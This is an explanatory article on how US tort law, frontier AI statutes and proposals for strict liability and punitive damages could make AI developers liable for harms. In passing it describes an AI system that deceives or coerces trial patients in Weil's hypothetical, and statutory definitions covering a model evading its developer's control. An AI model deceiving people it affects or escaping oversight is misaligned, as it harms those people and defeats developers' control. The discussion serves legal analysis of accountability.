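# US tort scholars on AI statutes as the standard of care, strict liability and agency enforcement

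## How US courts decide whether a developer is liable

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and collect compensation. In the United States, state courts have made most of it case by case, so it applies to a new technology as soon as someone gets hurt, without new legislation. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan lists a dozen suits against chatbot companies, several of them over suicides, and notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five.

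Scholars disagree about how much a plaintiff suing an AI developer should have to prove. The default is negligence, which Ramakrishnan calls the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. In 2025 California and New York passed safety laws for "frontier developers", the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but it is unclear whether breaking one of those laws would by itself show carelessness. Scholars have also proposed different departures from negligence. Gabriel Weil would make developers of advanced AI pay for some harms even when they were careful. Catherine Sharkey would have courts judge AI as a product. Others would rely more on ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs and that an agency usually enforces.

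### What the plaintiff has to show

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must establish a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and an injury, and the claim fails if any one of these is not established. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Duty means that the defendant owed the victim care, which is nearly always true when the harm is physical. According to an essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a bystander who never signed up for the product can sue. But courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or purely emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent,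 which then defrauds a customer. Under current law, the customer would have no negligence claim. Judges also sometimes rule that a business owes no duty to people its customers hurt. Car dealers, for instance, need not check that buyers hold a driving licence. A developer whose model helped a criminal would presumably ask for a similar ruling, and how far courts would grant one is unsettled.

Breach is a failure to meet the standard of care, the level of caution the defendant owed. By default, that is the caution a reasonable person would have taken, and a jury decides what that was. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $1 million test would have removed a 1 percent chance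 of a $500 million accident. Then P × L is $5 million, and skipping the test was careless. Nobody has numbers this precise for an AI model, but lawyers on both sides argue about roughly this trade-off.

The test is objective. Choi writes that a hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeller knows, although neither would have to adopt research that has not yet become established practice. Following industry practice helps a defendant but is not enough on its own to avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, Hand held that a whole trade may lag behind what prudence requires. People may not agree on what prudence requires of AI developers. Choi recalls that long efforts to define "reasonable" software development ended with the field split into factions and little evidence that any one approach was safer.

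Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the connection between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable, which lawyers call proximate cause. A developer might concede that it skipped a safety measure but argue that the measure would have made no difference. It might also blame a user who manipulated the model with malicious prompts. Choi considers this second defence uncertain because courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable. He thinks a developer has a stronger argument when another company has retrained the model into something substantially different. He gives little weight to the claim that the model acted independently and so broke the chain of causation. California has since barred defendants from using AI autonomy as a defence.

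Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but owes no damages, and a developer that takes a reckless risk but harms no one is in the same position.

### How a statute can take over the question of breach

Suppose the driver hit a pedestrian while going 45 miles an hour in a 30 zone. In most states, under a rule called negligence per se, the judge adopts the speed limit as the standard of care because the legislature has already set the safe speed. The jury decides only whether the driver exceeded the limit and whether the speeding caused the injury. It does not decide whether 45 was a reasonable speed on that street, as it would under the ordinary test.

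The usual statement of the rule is section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of tort law that courts often follow but need not. As *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky 2018) explains, a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the legislature designed the statute to prevent the type of accident that followed and to protect a class of people that includes the victim. Under the Restatement, the rule also covers agency regulations, local ordinances and federal law, but it covers standards that private bodies write only if a legislature has adopted them.

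A parking rule illustrates the condition about the type of accident. A city bans parking beside fire hydrants so that firefighters can reach the water. If a house burns down because a parked car blocked the hose, the breach establishes carelessness. If a cyclist rides into the same car, it probably does not, because the ban was not meant to protect cyclists.

The condition about the victim can be just as strict. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a casebook chapter, reprints the case of Kevin McCarthy, a self-employed repairman who fell from a ladder behind a New Hampshire restaurant in 2010. He cited a state ladder statute, but it covered only public employers. He also cited federal workplace rules, but the court held that they could not support a negligence per se claim under state law. The court initially let him rely on a state labour regulation on ladders, then rejected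 it a few months later because it did not protect independent contractors like him. Like other plaintiffs who cannot use a statute, he would have to persuade a jury of ordinary negligence, in his case over grease on the pavement.

A breach that meets both conditions may still be excused. The excuses in section 15 include physical incapacity, a reasonable attempt to comply, not being in a position to know that the statute applied, and a greater danger from complying than from not complying. Ignorance of the law, a sincere belief that the statute is unwise, and an industry habit of ignoring it are not excuses.

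An unexcused breach of a statute proves only that the defendant was careless. The plaintiff must still show that the breach caused the injury. If a driver with a broken tail light hits someone crossing in front of the car, the driver has broken a safety law, but the tail light had nothing to do with the accident, so the pedestrian must prove some other fault. When a company has broken an AI statute, the dispute may well end up being about causation.

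A defendant's compliance with a statute helps its case much less than a violation would help the plaintiff's. Under section 16, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury may find it insufficient. A motorist who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent, because lawmakers set the limit as a minimum standard of care for ordinary conditions. Kritchevsky reports that, according to the Restatement's commentary, compliance may also not be enough because lawmakers may pay too little attention to potential victims. If nothing about the situation is unusual, a judge can still rule that compliance was enough.

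The Restatement's main reason for letting a statute bind a jury is deference to the legislature. It would be awkward for a court to call conduct reasonable when the legislature has forbidden it, and the legislature speaks for the community with more authority than a jury does. Kritchevsky objects that statutes, like industry customs, go out of date and fit some situations badly, and courts let juries weigh customs case by case. She would treat a breach of a statute only as evidence of negligence, unless the legislature intended it to decide the matter. Most courts have not followed her, but her objection has some force for rules about a technology that changes between legislative sessions.

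### California, New York and other states

The drafters of Section 14 say it describes the law in a strong majority of states. Kritchevsky reports that they cite four states where a breach creates only a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut, and about a dozen where it is only some evidence of negligence for the jury to weigh.

Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was negligent if four conditions are met: the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation of a public entity; the violation proximately caused death or injury to a person or property; the harm was of the kind the rule was designed to prevent; and the victim was in the class the rule was designed to protect (Public.Law, *Evidence Code section 669*). The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to comply with the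 law would have done in the circumstances. According to the notes to the state's standard jury instructions, the party claiming the excuse must prove it, and courts should allow the attempted-compliance argument only in special cases (Justia, *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*). A developer with a well-documented compliance programme could try this argument, but it might not succeed. In California, too, compliance does not prove care, according to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*.

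New York's highest court explained in *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001) that violating a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se, while violating a local ordinance is only evidence of negligence. Under the pattern jury instruction that Kritchevsky quotes, jurors must hold a defendant liable if it violated such a statute and the violation was a substantial factor in causing the injury. She adds that New York has never treated agency regulations the same way as statutes. A developer's liability there can therefore depend on whether a requirement is in the statute itself or in a rule that an agency wrote later.

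### Suing under the statute itself

Negligence per se is easy to confuse with a private right of action, which exists when a statute lets individuals sue for its breach. The breach is then the claim itself, and the statute sets what the plaintiff must prove and can collect. As examples, Ramakrishnan cites California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which lets people sue over certain injuries, and a 2026 Florida bill that proposed up to $10,000 per violation for minors and their guardians.

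Without such a grant, the plaintiff has to sue for ordinary negligence and can use the statute only to show breach. In *Hull v. Safeway* (2007), as quoted by the legal research company Alexi, a California appeal court said that negligence per se is a presumption that changes who has to prove what, not a separate tort. A statute that only a state attorney general can enforce may therefore still help a private plaintiff, unless the legislature has ruled that out.

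### Liability without proof of carelessness

Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm without proof of carelessness. Courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, and the textbook case is blasting with explosives. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that it suits AI because the injured party need not prove negligence.

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) imposes strict liability only if an activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and only if the activity is not in "common usage". Driving kills many people but falls outside the rule because nearly everyone does it. Common usage was one of six factors for courts to weigh in the previous Restatement, but Ramakrishnan stresses that in the Third it rules out strict liability altogether. He also notes that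 courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and not to those who sell them, on the view that the danger must lie in the activity itself.

Products liability is the set of rules on harm from defective products, and the law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack in it.
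- A design defect affects every unit. Under the Restatement (Third), the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.
- A failure to warn is the absence of reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks, for example on a medicine that reacts badly with alcohol.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where the maker's care is no defence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) gives the traditional account of products liability as strict liability for commercial sellers, but Choi observes that ideas of reasonableness now govern most of it. Some states also ask whether a product was as safe as consumers expect, a test that depends less on the maker's conduct. These rules apply only to products, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court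 has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, produces the Restatements. Its Council voted in October 2024 to begin work on AI, according to the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads the drafting, and Ramakrishnan has since joined him. They will write "principles" rather than a Restatement because there are too few decided cases to restate, as Geistfeld explains in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The principles will cover bodily injury and property damage, leaving defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects.

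The project is still at an early stage. The American Law Institute's project page, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, lists only one Council vote, the one to begin, and only members and participants can read the drafts. The advisers include Sharkey and Choi, several judges, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Institute scheduled a meeting for 30 October 2026 to discuss a Preliminary Draft. The text still needs approval by the Council and the membership to become the Institute's official position. The law firm Ballard Spahr, in *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026), expects courts to face these questions long before a final volume appears.

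## Would breaking California's or New York's frontier AI law prove negligence?

A violation might prove negligence, but most plaintiffs would struggle to use one that way. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to publish and report information, and they are meant to prevent disasters much larger than a typical injury. Neither law addresses negligence suits.

### What the laws require

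California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

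- write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
- publish a transparency report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
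- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

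New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, effective 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026 (Wiley law firm, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with one very close to California's law (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

Many descriptions of the RAISE Act still refer to the repealed version, which contained a ban that the current version lacks. As PYMNTS summarised it, developers could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

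Losing the ban matters less to negligence plaintiffs than it may seem, because a jury applying it would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, as it does in an ordinary negligence case. A speed limit leaves no such question for the jury. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, draw a similar distinction. They write that courts usually let a specific rule, such as a law requiring headlights at night, set the standard of care, while a general one, such as the federal duty to provide a safe workplace, may only inform a court's view of what was reasonable.

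Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these duties. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (audits from January 2028) |
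| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Express bar on private suits | No | Yes | Yes |

### A skipped test and a hospital attack

Few scholars have written at length about negligence per se under these laws, so the analysis here applies the ordinary test in section 14 of the Restatement and does not come from a published argument. Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but skips the test for one model because it is in a hurry to launch. A criminal uses that model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a brain injury because her treatment comes hours late.

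Breach is the easiest part of the plaintiff's case. Both laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework and penalise it for failing to. The developer might object that it wrote the framework itself, and that section 14 covers private standards only if a legislature has adopted them. The plaintiff would answer that the legislature adopted the framework when it ordered the developer to comply with it.

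Hurwitz and Lu discuss a Michigan federal case, *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), that partly supports both sides. The court treated the company's internal standards only as evidence of carelessness, but the company's failure to meet a federal permit condition supported negligence per se. A frontier AI framework resembles both, since the company writes it and a statute makes it binding.

The patient never used the model, but that should not matter because the legislative findings in both states refer to protecting the public, which includes her.

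The type of harm is a more serious problem. The developer would argue that lawmakers were worried about catastrophes and left single injuries to other law. The patient would say that the 50-person threshold determines which risks a developer must prepare for, and that an attack capable of hurting hundreds is the kind of accident the laws are meant to prevent, even if it injured only one person. Similarly, a rule meant to stop a dam from flooding a town presumably protects the one person who drowns when the dam partly fails. She could add that both laws treat a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it injures even one person. The developer's reading probably fits the wording better, because the framework duties all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The objection would not apply if the attack had seriously injured more than 50 patients.

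Whether the attack fits the definition also depends on how the criminal used the model. It fits if he gave the model a goal and left it to work alone, but probably not if he directed it step by step. If he did direct it that way, the developer could argue that testing for that sort of misuse was voluntary.

Causation may be harder still. The patient must prove that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have delayed the release or added safeguards, and that this would have prevented her injury. The developer could reply that the criminal would have used a competitor's model instead. The framework may help her prove the second point, because it has to describe how the developer applies safeguards in response to test results. If the developer promised in it to hold back any model that failed, she can cite that promise as evidence that it would have delayed the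 release.

The criminal's involvement does not necessarily protect the developer. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write that courts now tend to excuse a defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. They think this will be harder for companies to claim when they have publicly acknowledged misuse risks. A promise to test for cyberattacks is one such acknowledgement. However, the RAISE Act still allows a developer to argue that someone else was responsible.

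Even if the plaintiff cannot show that the statute was meant to prevent the type of harm she suffered, the skipped test remains relevant. Hurwitz and Lu note that a statute aimed at a different harm can still influence how a court judges the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff would then have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test, and the developer's promise to run it would be good evidence.

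### A late incident report

Now suppose the developer learned of the attack the same day but took six weeks to report it. Breach would be easy to prove if the attack counted as a critical safety incident, which again may depend on its scale. But the patient was hurt before any report was due, so the delay did not injure her.

A patient at a second hospital, which the same criminal attacked a month later, would have a better claim, because California's legislature wanted prompt reports so that officials could respond to emerging dangers. She would still have to show that officials would have warned her hospital in time. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the agencies that receive them may pass them on but have no express duty to warn potential victims.

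### Duties to disclose and duties to act

The incident report illustrates a general difficulty with disclosure rules. Driving at night without headlights is itself dangerous, but a developer may have a safe model without publishing a transparency report, or a dangerous one despite publishing on time.

In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), which Hurwitz and Lu describe, an unlicensed practitioner injured a patient. New York's highest court refused to treat the missing licence as proof of careless treatment and required a logical connection between the neglected duty and the alleged negligence. A missing transparency report seems much like a missing licence. The duty to comply with a framework is different because it governs the developer's conduct, but the developer decides what the framework contains.

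Illinois has added a duty to act whose terms developers cannot set themselves. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its models' risks and safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have no financial interest in the developer. An August 2025 draft of California's SB 53 also had an audit section, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), but the final law has none.

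If the developer in the hospital example had hired no auditor, the patient could point to a concrete breach of the Illinois law. She would still need to prove that an audit would have caught the missing test before the attack. Unlike a speed limit, an audit requirement also doesn't set a specific level of safety. The audit reports themselves may be more useful to plaintiffs, because a report that flagged the missing test would show that the developer knew the test was missing. Developers must keep the reports for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

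### The case for using the statutes

The Restatement's argument that courts should defer to the legislature applies here, because lawmakers in both states have decided that large developers must keep their published safety promises.

Using the statute also makes liability easier to predict, at least where the promise is specific. Choi writes that negligence per se suits well-defined situations such as traffic safety. He complains that early AI standards are vague, citing the federal AI Risk Management Framework, which leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". A 72-hour deadline or a promise to run a named test before every release is much more definite than that, but a promise to "manage cyber risk responsibly" is not.

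A specific promise would also reduce the court's dependence on experts, because finding out whether a developer ran the test it promised takes much less expertise than deciding whether a careful developer would have run it. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that judges and juries arguably lack the technical knowledge to assess a developer's care, and that many leading researchers who could advise them have close professional and social ties to AI companies.

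The same authors argue that tort liability gives companies another reason to obey safety rules, because courts treat a breach as powerful evidence of negligence. They think this matters most where regulators have trouble detecting violations. They wrote in 2024, before either law existed, but the size of the laws' penalties supports their point. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and far less for the biggest companies. Damages for injuries to many hospital patients could be much larger.

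### The case against

If developers can be held liable for each specific promise, they will make fewer of them. A company's lawyers could replace "we will test every model" with "we will test models where appropriate". California leaves room for this because a framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires detail about how the developer "handles" it. In both states, a developer can also drop a promise by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

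It is reasonable to worry that negligence suits would push developers to make vaguer promises, but existing penalties already encourage vagueness, and nobody has measured how much the suits would add. A developer that dropped a test all its competitors ran would still risk an ordinary negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the related concern that companies may avoid investigating or documenting risks in case the record helps a plaintiff. One remedy they suggest is to require both, which the new laws partly do.

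The other main objection is that lawmakers gave enforcement to the attorney general, not to private plaintiffs. A civil penalty under California's law "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General", but this clause does not mention damages. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California's law, unlike New York's and Illinois's, does not expressly bar private suits. New York's clause is broader, because it forbids courts to read the RAISE Act as giving individuals a right to sue "associated with" a violation.

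As worded, these clauses do not stop a plaintiff from citing a violation in a negligence suit. New York's prevents people from suing for the violation itself, and California's reserves only the penalties. Both laws provide that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A New York defendant could argue that "associated with" covers any claim that relies on a violation, but that reading would be hard to reconcile with the preservation of existing remedies. Neither legislature expressly barred the use of violations in negligence cases, though each could have done so.

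A court could still decline to adopt the statute as the standard of care. Hurwitz and Lu observe that courts often consider a regulatory requirement without treating it as binding when it comes without a private right of action. California judges may have less freedom to do this, because the state's Evidence Code requires them to presume negligence when a violation meets the code's conditions. The attorney general clause therefore looks like a weaker defence in California than the argument about the type of harm.

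### How courts have treated technical standards

The rest of Hurwitz and Lu's article offers some evidence of how courts behave. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for terms such as "industry standard" near "liability", read the results, and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way. They summarised the cases and outlined their analysis, then had ChatGPT look for further patterns and write a first draft, which Hurwitz revised.

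Hurwitz and Lu found that meeting a standard almost never settled a case, and failing to meet one rarely did so by itself. In a 2022 Georgia case, for example, a federal court let jurors consider international safety standards as one factor but would not tell them that a violation was automatically a breach. Much of the argument in these cases was about whether the jury should hear about a standard at all, or whether an expert witness had applied it properly. They expect litigants to use AI standards in the same way, as evidence and as support for expert testimony.

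They warn that the sample is not comprehensive and offer it as a source of categories and recurring questions. Their search terms favoured industry and technical standards over statutes, and they acknowledge that a standard carries more weight when it is part of a statute, regulation or permit. Their results are therefore better evidence of how a court would treat a developer's voluntary policies than of how it would treat a breach of SB 53.

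### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A court has already ruled on negligence per se in one AI case, though under a much older kind of law. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead.

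The order cites one statute as the basis for the negligence per se claim, Florida's Computer Pornography and Child Exploitation Prevention Act. The Act makes it an offence to intentionally simulate sexual activity live online when one knows, or should know, that a child under 16 is watching. The defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged any simulated sexual activity. The judge noted that the complaint quoted several sexual exchanges, including one in which a chatbot described kissing Sewell passionately. She let the claim proceed because neither side had offered more than bare assertions about whether such exchanges met the statute's definition.

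The order is weak support for future plaintiffs. On a motion to dismiss, the judge had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true, and she discussed the claim in little more than a page. She did not consider whether lawmakers meant the statute to prevent suicide, the sort of question that would be hardest for plaintiffs under SB 53. Still, the order shows that a claim can survive such a motion when it relies on a statute that legislators wrote without chatbots in mind.

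The judge gave more attention to whether Character.AI is a product. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products, and she cited failed suits over video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court had ruled in 2022 that Lyft's app was a product in a case about the app's allegedly distracting design. She similarly treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concern defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks or the chatbots' humanlike mannerisms, but not where they concern the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

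No jury tested any of this. Garcia's suit was among those that Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen it. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the other suits came from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the court filings did not disclose the terms. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlements, so it could be years before an appeal court decides how negligence per se applies to AI developers.

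## Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, doubts that negligence suits can make AI developers careful enough. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for developers of advanced AI. He would also let juries award punitive damages (money beyond compensation) for disasters that a developer risked but that didn't happen.

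The Oregon Law Review is due to publish the paper in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The 2024 abstract began with punitive damages and listed strict liability among several other reforms, but the new subtitle puts strict liability first. Ramakrishnan cites the newer version for an argument about causation and for the suggestion that courts might treat general-purpose models more strictly than narrow ones. Weil has also written a manuscript on strict liability, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026). His overall plan seems much the same, since the notice for a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026) lists strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

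### Why Weil thinks negligence is not enough

A developer stands to lose far less from a catastrophe than everyone else does. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil imagines a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company would take that bet, even though its expected gain is $50 billion and the expected loss to the world is $80 billion, if each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use.

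Negligence law corrects this only when the plaintiff can name a reasonable precaution that the developer missed. Weil argues that courts examine precautions one at a time and do not consider whether the developer should have trained or released the model at all. Economists make a similar point about driving. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the detour careless. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the detour only when it was worth the extra risk. Weil's 2026 manuscript applies this argument to AI failures that come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", where the plaintiff has no missed precaution to name.

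Ramakrishnan answers that negligence can cover the decision to release a product. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He doubts jurors would excuse a company for releasing a dangerous model on the grounds that it could not control the model, and he found no AI developer that had tried this defence. OpenAI, for example, responded to a family's lawsuit over their teenager's suicide by saying that it had tested the model thoroughly.

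A weaker form of Weil's argument still holds. A jury can find a developer negligent for releasing a model only if it finds the risk unreasonable. If the model is useful enough to justify its release, a careful developer owes nothing under negligence to the people the model injures.

Weil also objects that causation is hard to prove under negligence law. A plaintiff must connect her injury to the precaution the developer skipped, and it is difficult to trace why an AI model did what it did. Under strict liability, she would only have to show that the model caused the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often require less proof of causation once carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence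 caused it.

### Asking a court for strict liability

Weil mainly relies on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to argue for strict liability through the courts. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It.*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He acknowledges that applying the doctrine to AI would extend it significantly, but he thinks the extension fits the doctrine's purpose.

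A judge, not a jury, would decide whether training or deploying a model is abnormally dangerous. If one company trained the model, another retrained it and a third sold it, strict liability would apply to each company whose step was abnormally dangerous, and the others would be liable only for negligence. Weil also wants courts to take a broad view of which AI harms are foreseeable, so that fewer claims fail on proximate cause.

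The "common usage" bar in section 20 of the Restatement is a serious obstacle to strict liability. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers learn to build them, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. A plaintiff could reply that only a few companies train such models, even if many people use them, but that argument will weaken if more developers start training them.

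A legislature could simply declare that strict liability applies, and could do so before anyone is hurt, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

### How the punitive damages would work

Strict liability alone would not make developers pay for the largest harms. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt before it could compensate their families. Weil calls these uninsurable risks. He told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion, although his paper put the threshold for uninsurable risk at $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more coverage.

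His solution is to make the developer pay for the uninsurable risk, through punitive damages, when a smaller, related accident leads to a lawsuit. Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk* sets out the calculation and gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some fall ill and sue. The developer could not have been confident in advance that a system that would deceive or coerce patients would do nothing worse.

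Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing a model creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident whose victim could sue for $5 million.

1. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 trillion divided by one million, or $100 million.
2. A court can charge for that risk only if the smaller accident happens, which is one time in ten.
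3. The punitive award therefore has to be ten times $100 million, or $1 billion, on top of the $5 million in compensation.

Across many such releases, the developer would pay an average of $100 million per release in punitive damages, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophic risk it created. The developer would then have a financial reason to spend up to $100 million to remove that risk.

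Weil's formula for the punitive award to one plaintiff is S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA), where:

- N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct;
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages;
- CT is the total compensable harm that the conduct was expected to cause;
- EP is the percentage fall in uninsurable risk for each 1 percent by which precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury;
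- EA is the average of that figure across all the compensable harms.

In the illustration, N is $100 million, CP is $5 million and CT is $500,000 (a one-in-ten chance of $5 million). If EP equals EA, the formula gives $1 billion.

That result depends on Weil's definition of CT as the harm expected at the time of release. But he also writes that estimating CT means working out how much harm the system actually did. On that second reading, CT would be $5 million and the award only $100 million. The developer would pay it one time in ten, so it would bear a tenth of the risk it created. Only the first reading achieves Weil's aim of making developers expect to pay for all the harm they expect to cause.

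The last fraction gives more weight to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. With an EP of 0.2 and an average of 0.8, the $1 billion award would fall to $250 million, and plaintiffs with a higher EP would receive more. A developer that made small accidents rarer without reducing the uninsurable risk would pay less compensation, but its expected punitive damages would stay the same unless it eliminated those accidents entirely.

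The rule works badly for catastrophes that smaller accidents rarely precede. If the smaller accident happened only once in 10,000 releases, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. The rule also works badly when the potential loss is extreme. With human extinction valued at $80 quadrillion, as in the bet above, the same one-in-a-million risk would require an $800 billion award even if one release in ten led to a lawsuit.

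### Putting a number on the risk

N is the hardest to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. The sum of the expected harms is a minimum, because the evaluators will have missed some possibilities. Jurors would have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it at the time. The accident may still help to show what the developer should have known.

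Expert witnesses would disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe. One might put it at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, which would change the award a thousandfold. Weil told AXRP that this matters less than it seems, because developers respond to the award they expect, and jurors' mistakes cancel out if they are not biased in one direction. That is optimistic, because nobody has shown that juries would be right on average.

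The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula in which the award grows with the number of danger signs from a checklist that are present in the case. Weil finds the checklist arbitrary, but he would accept a statutory formula if it tracked the risk well.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024, republished by the Institute for Law & AI), Weil concedes that unrealised risks are very hard to estimate and adds that regulators and funders must also estimate them, at least implicitly. This is true, but a regulator can require a safety test without putting a dollar value on human extinction.

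### Legal limits on punitive awards

Under current law, punitive damages require malice or recklessness. A developer that took reasonable care showed neither, so punitive damages would be unavailable in the cases that strict liability adds. Weil would drop the requirement. A legislature could do this for AI alone, but a court would find it hard to do so without changing the rule for everyone else.

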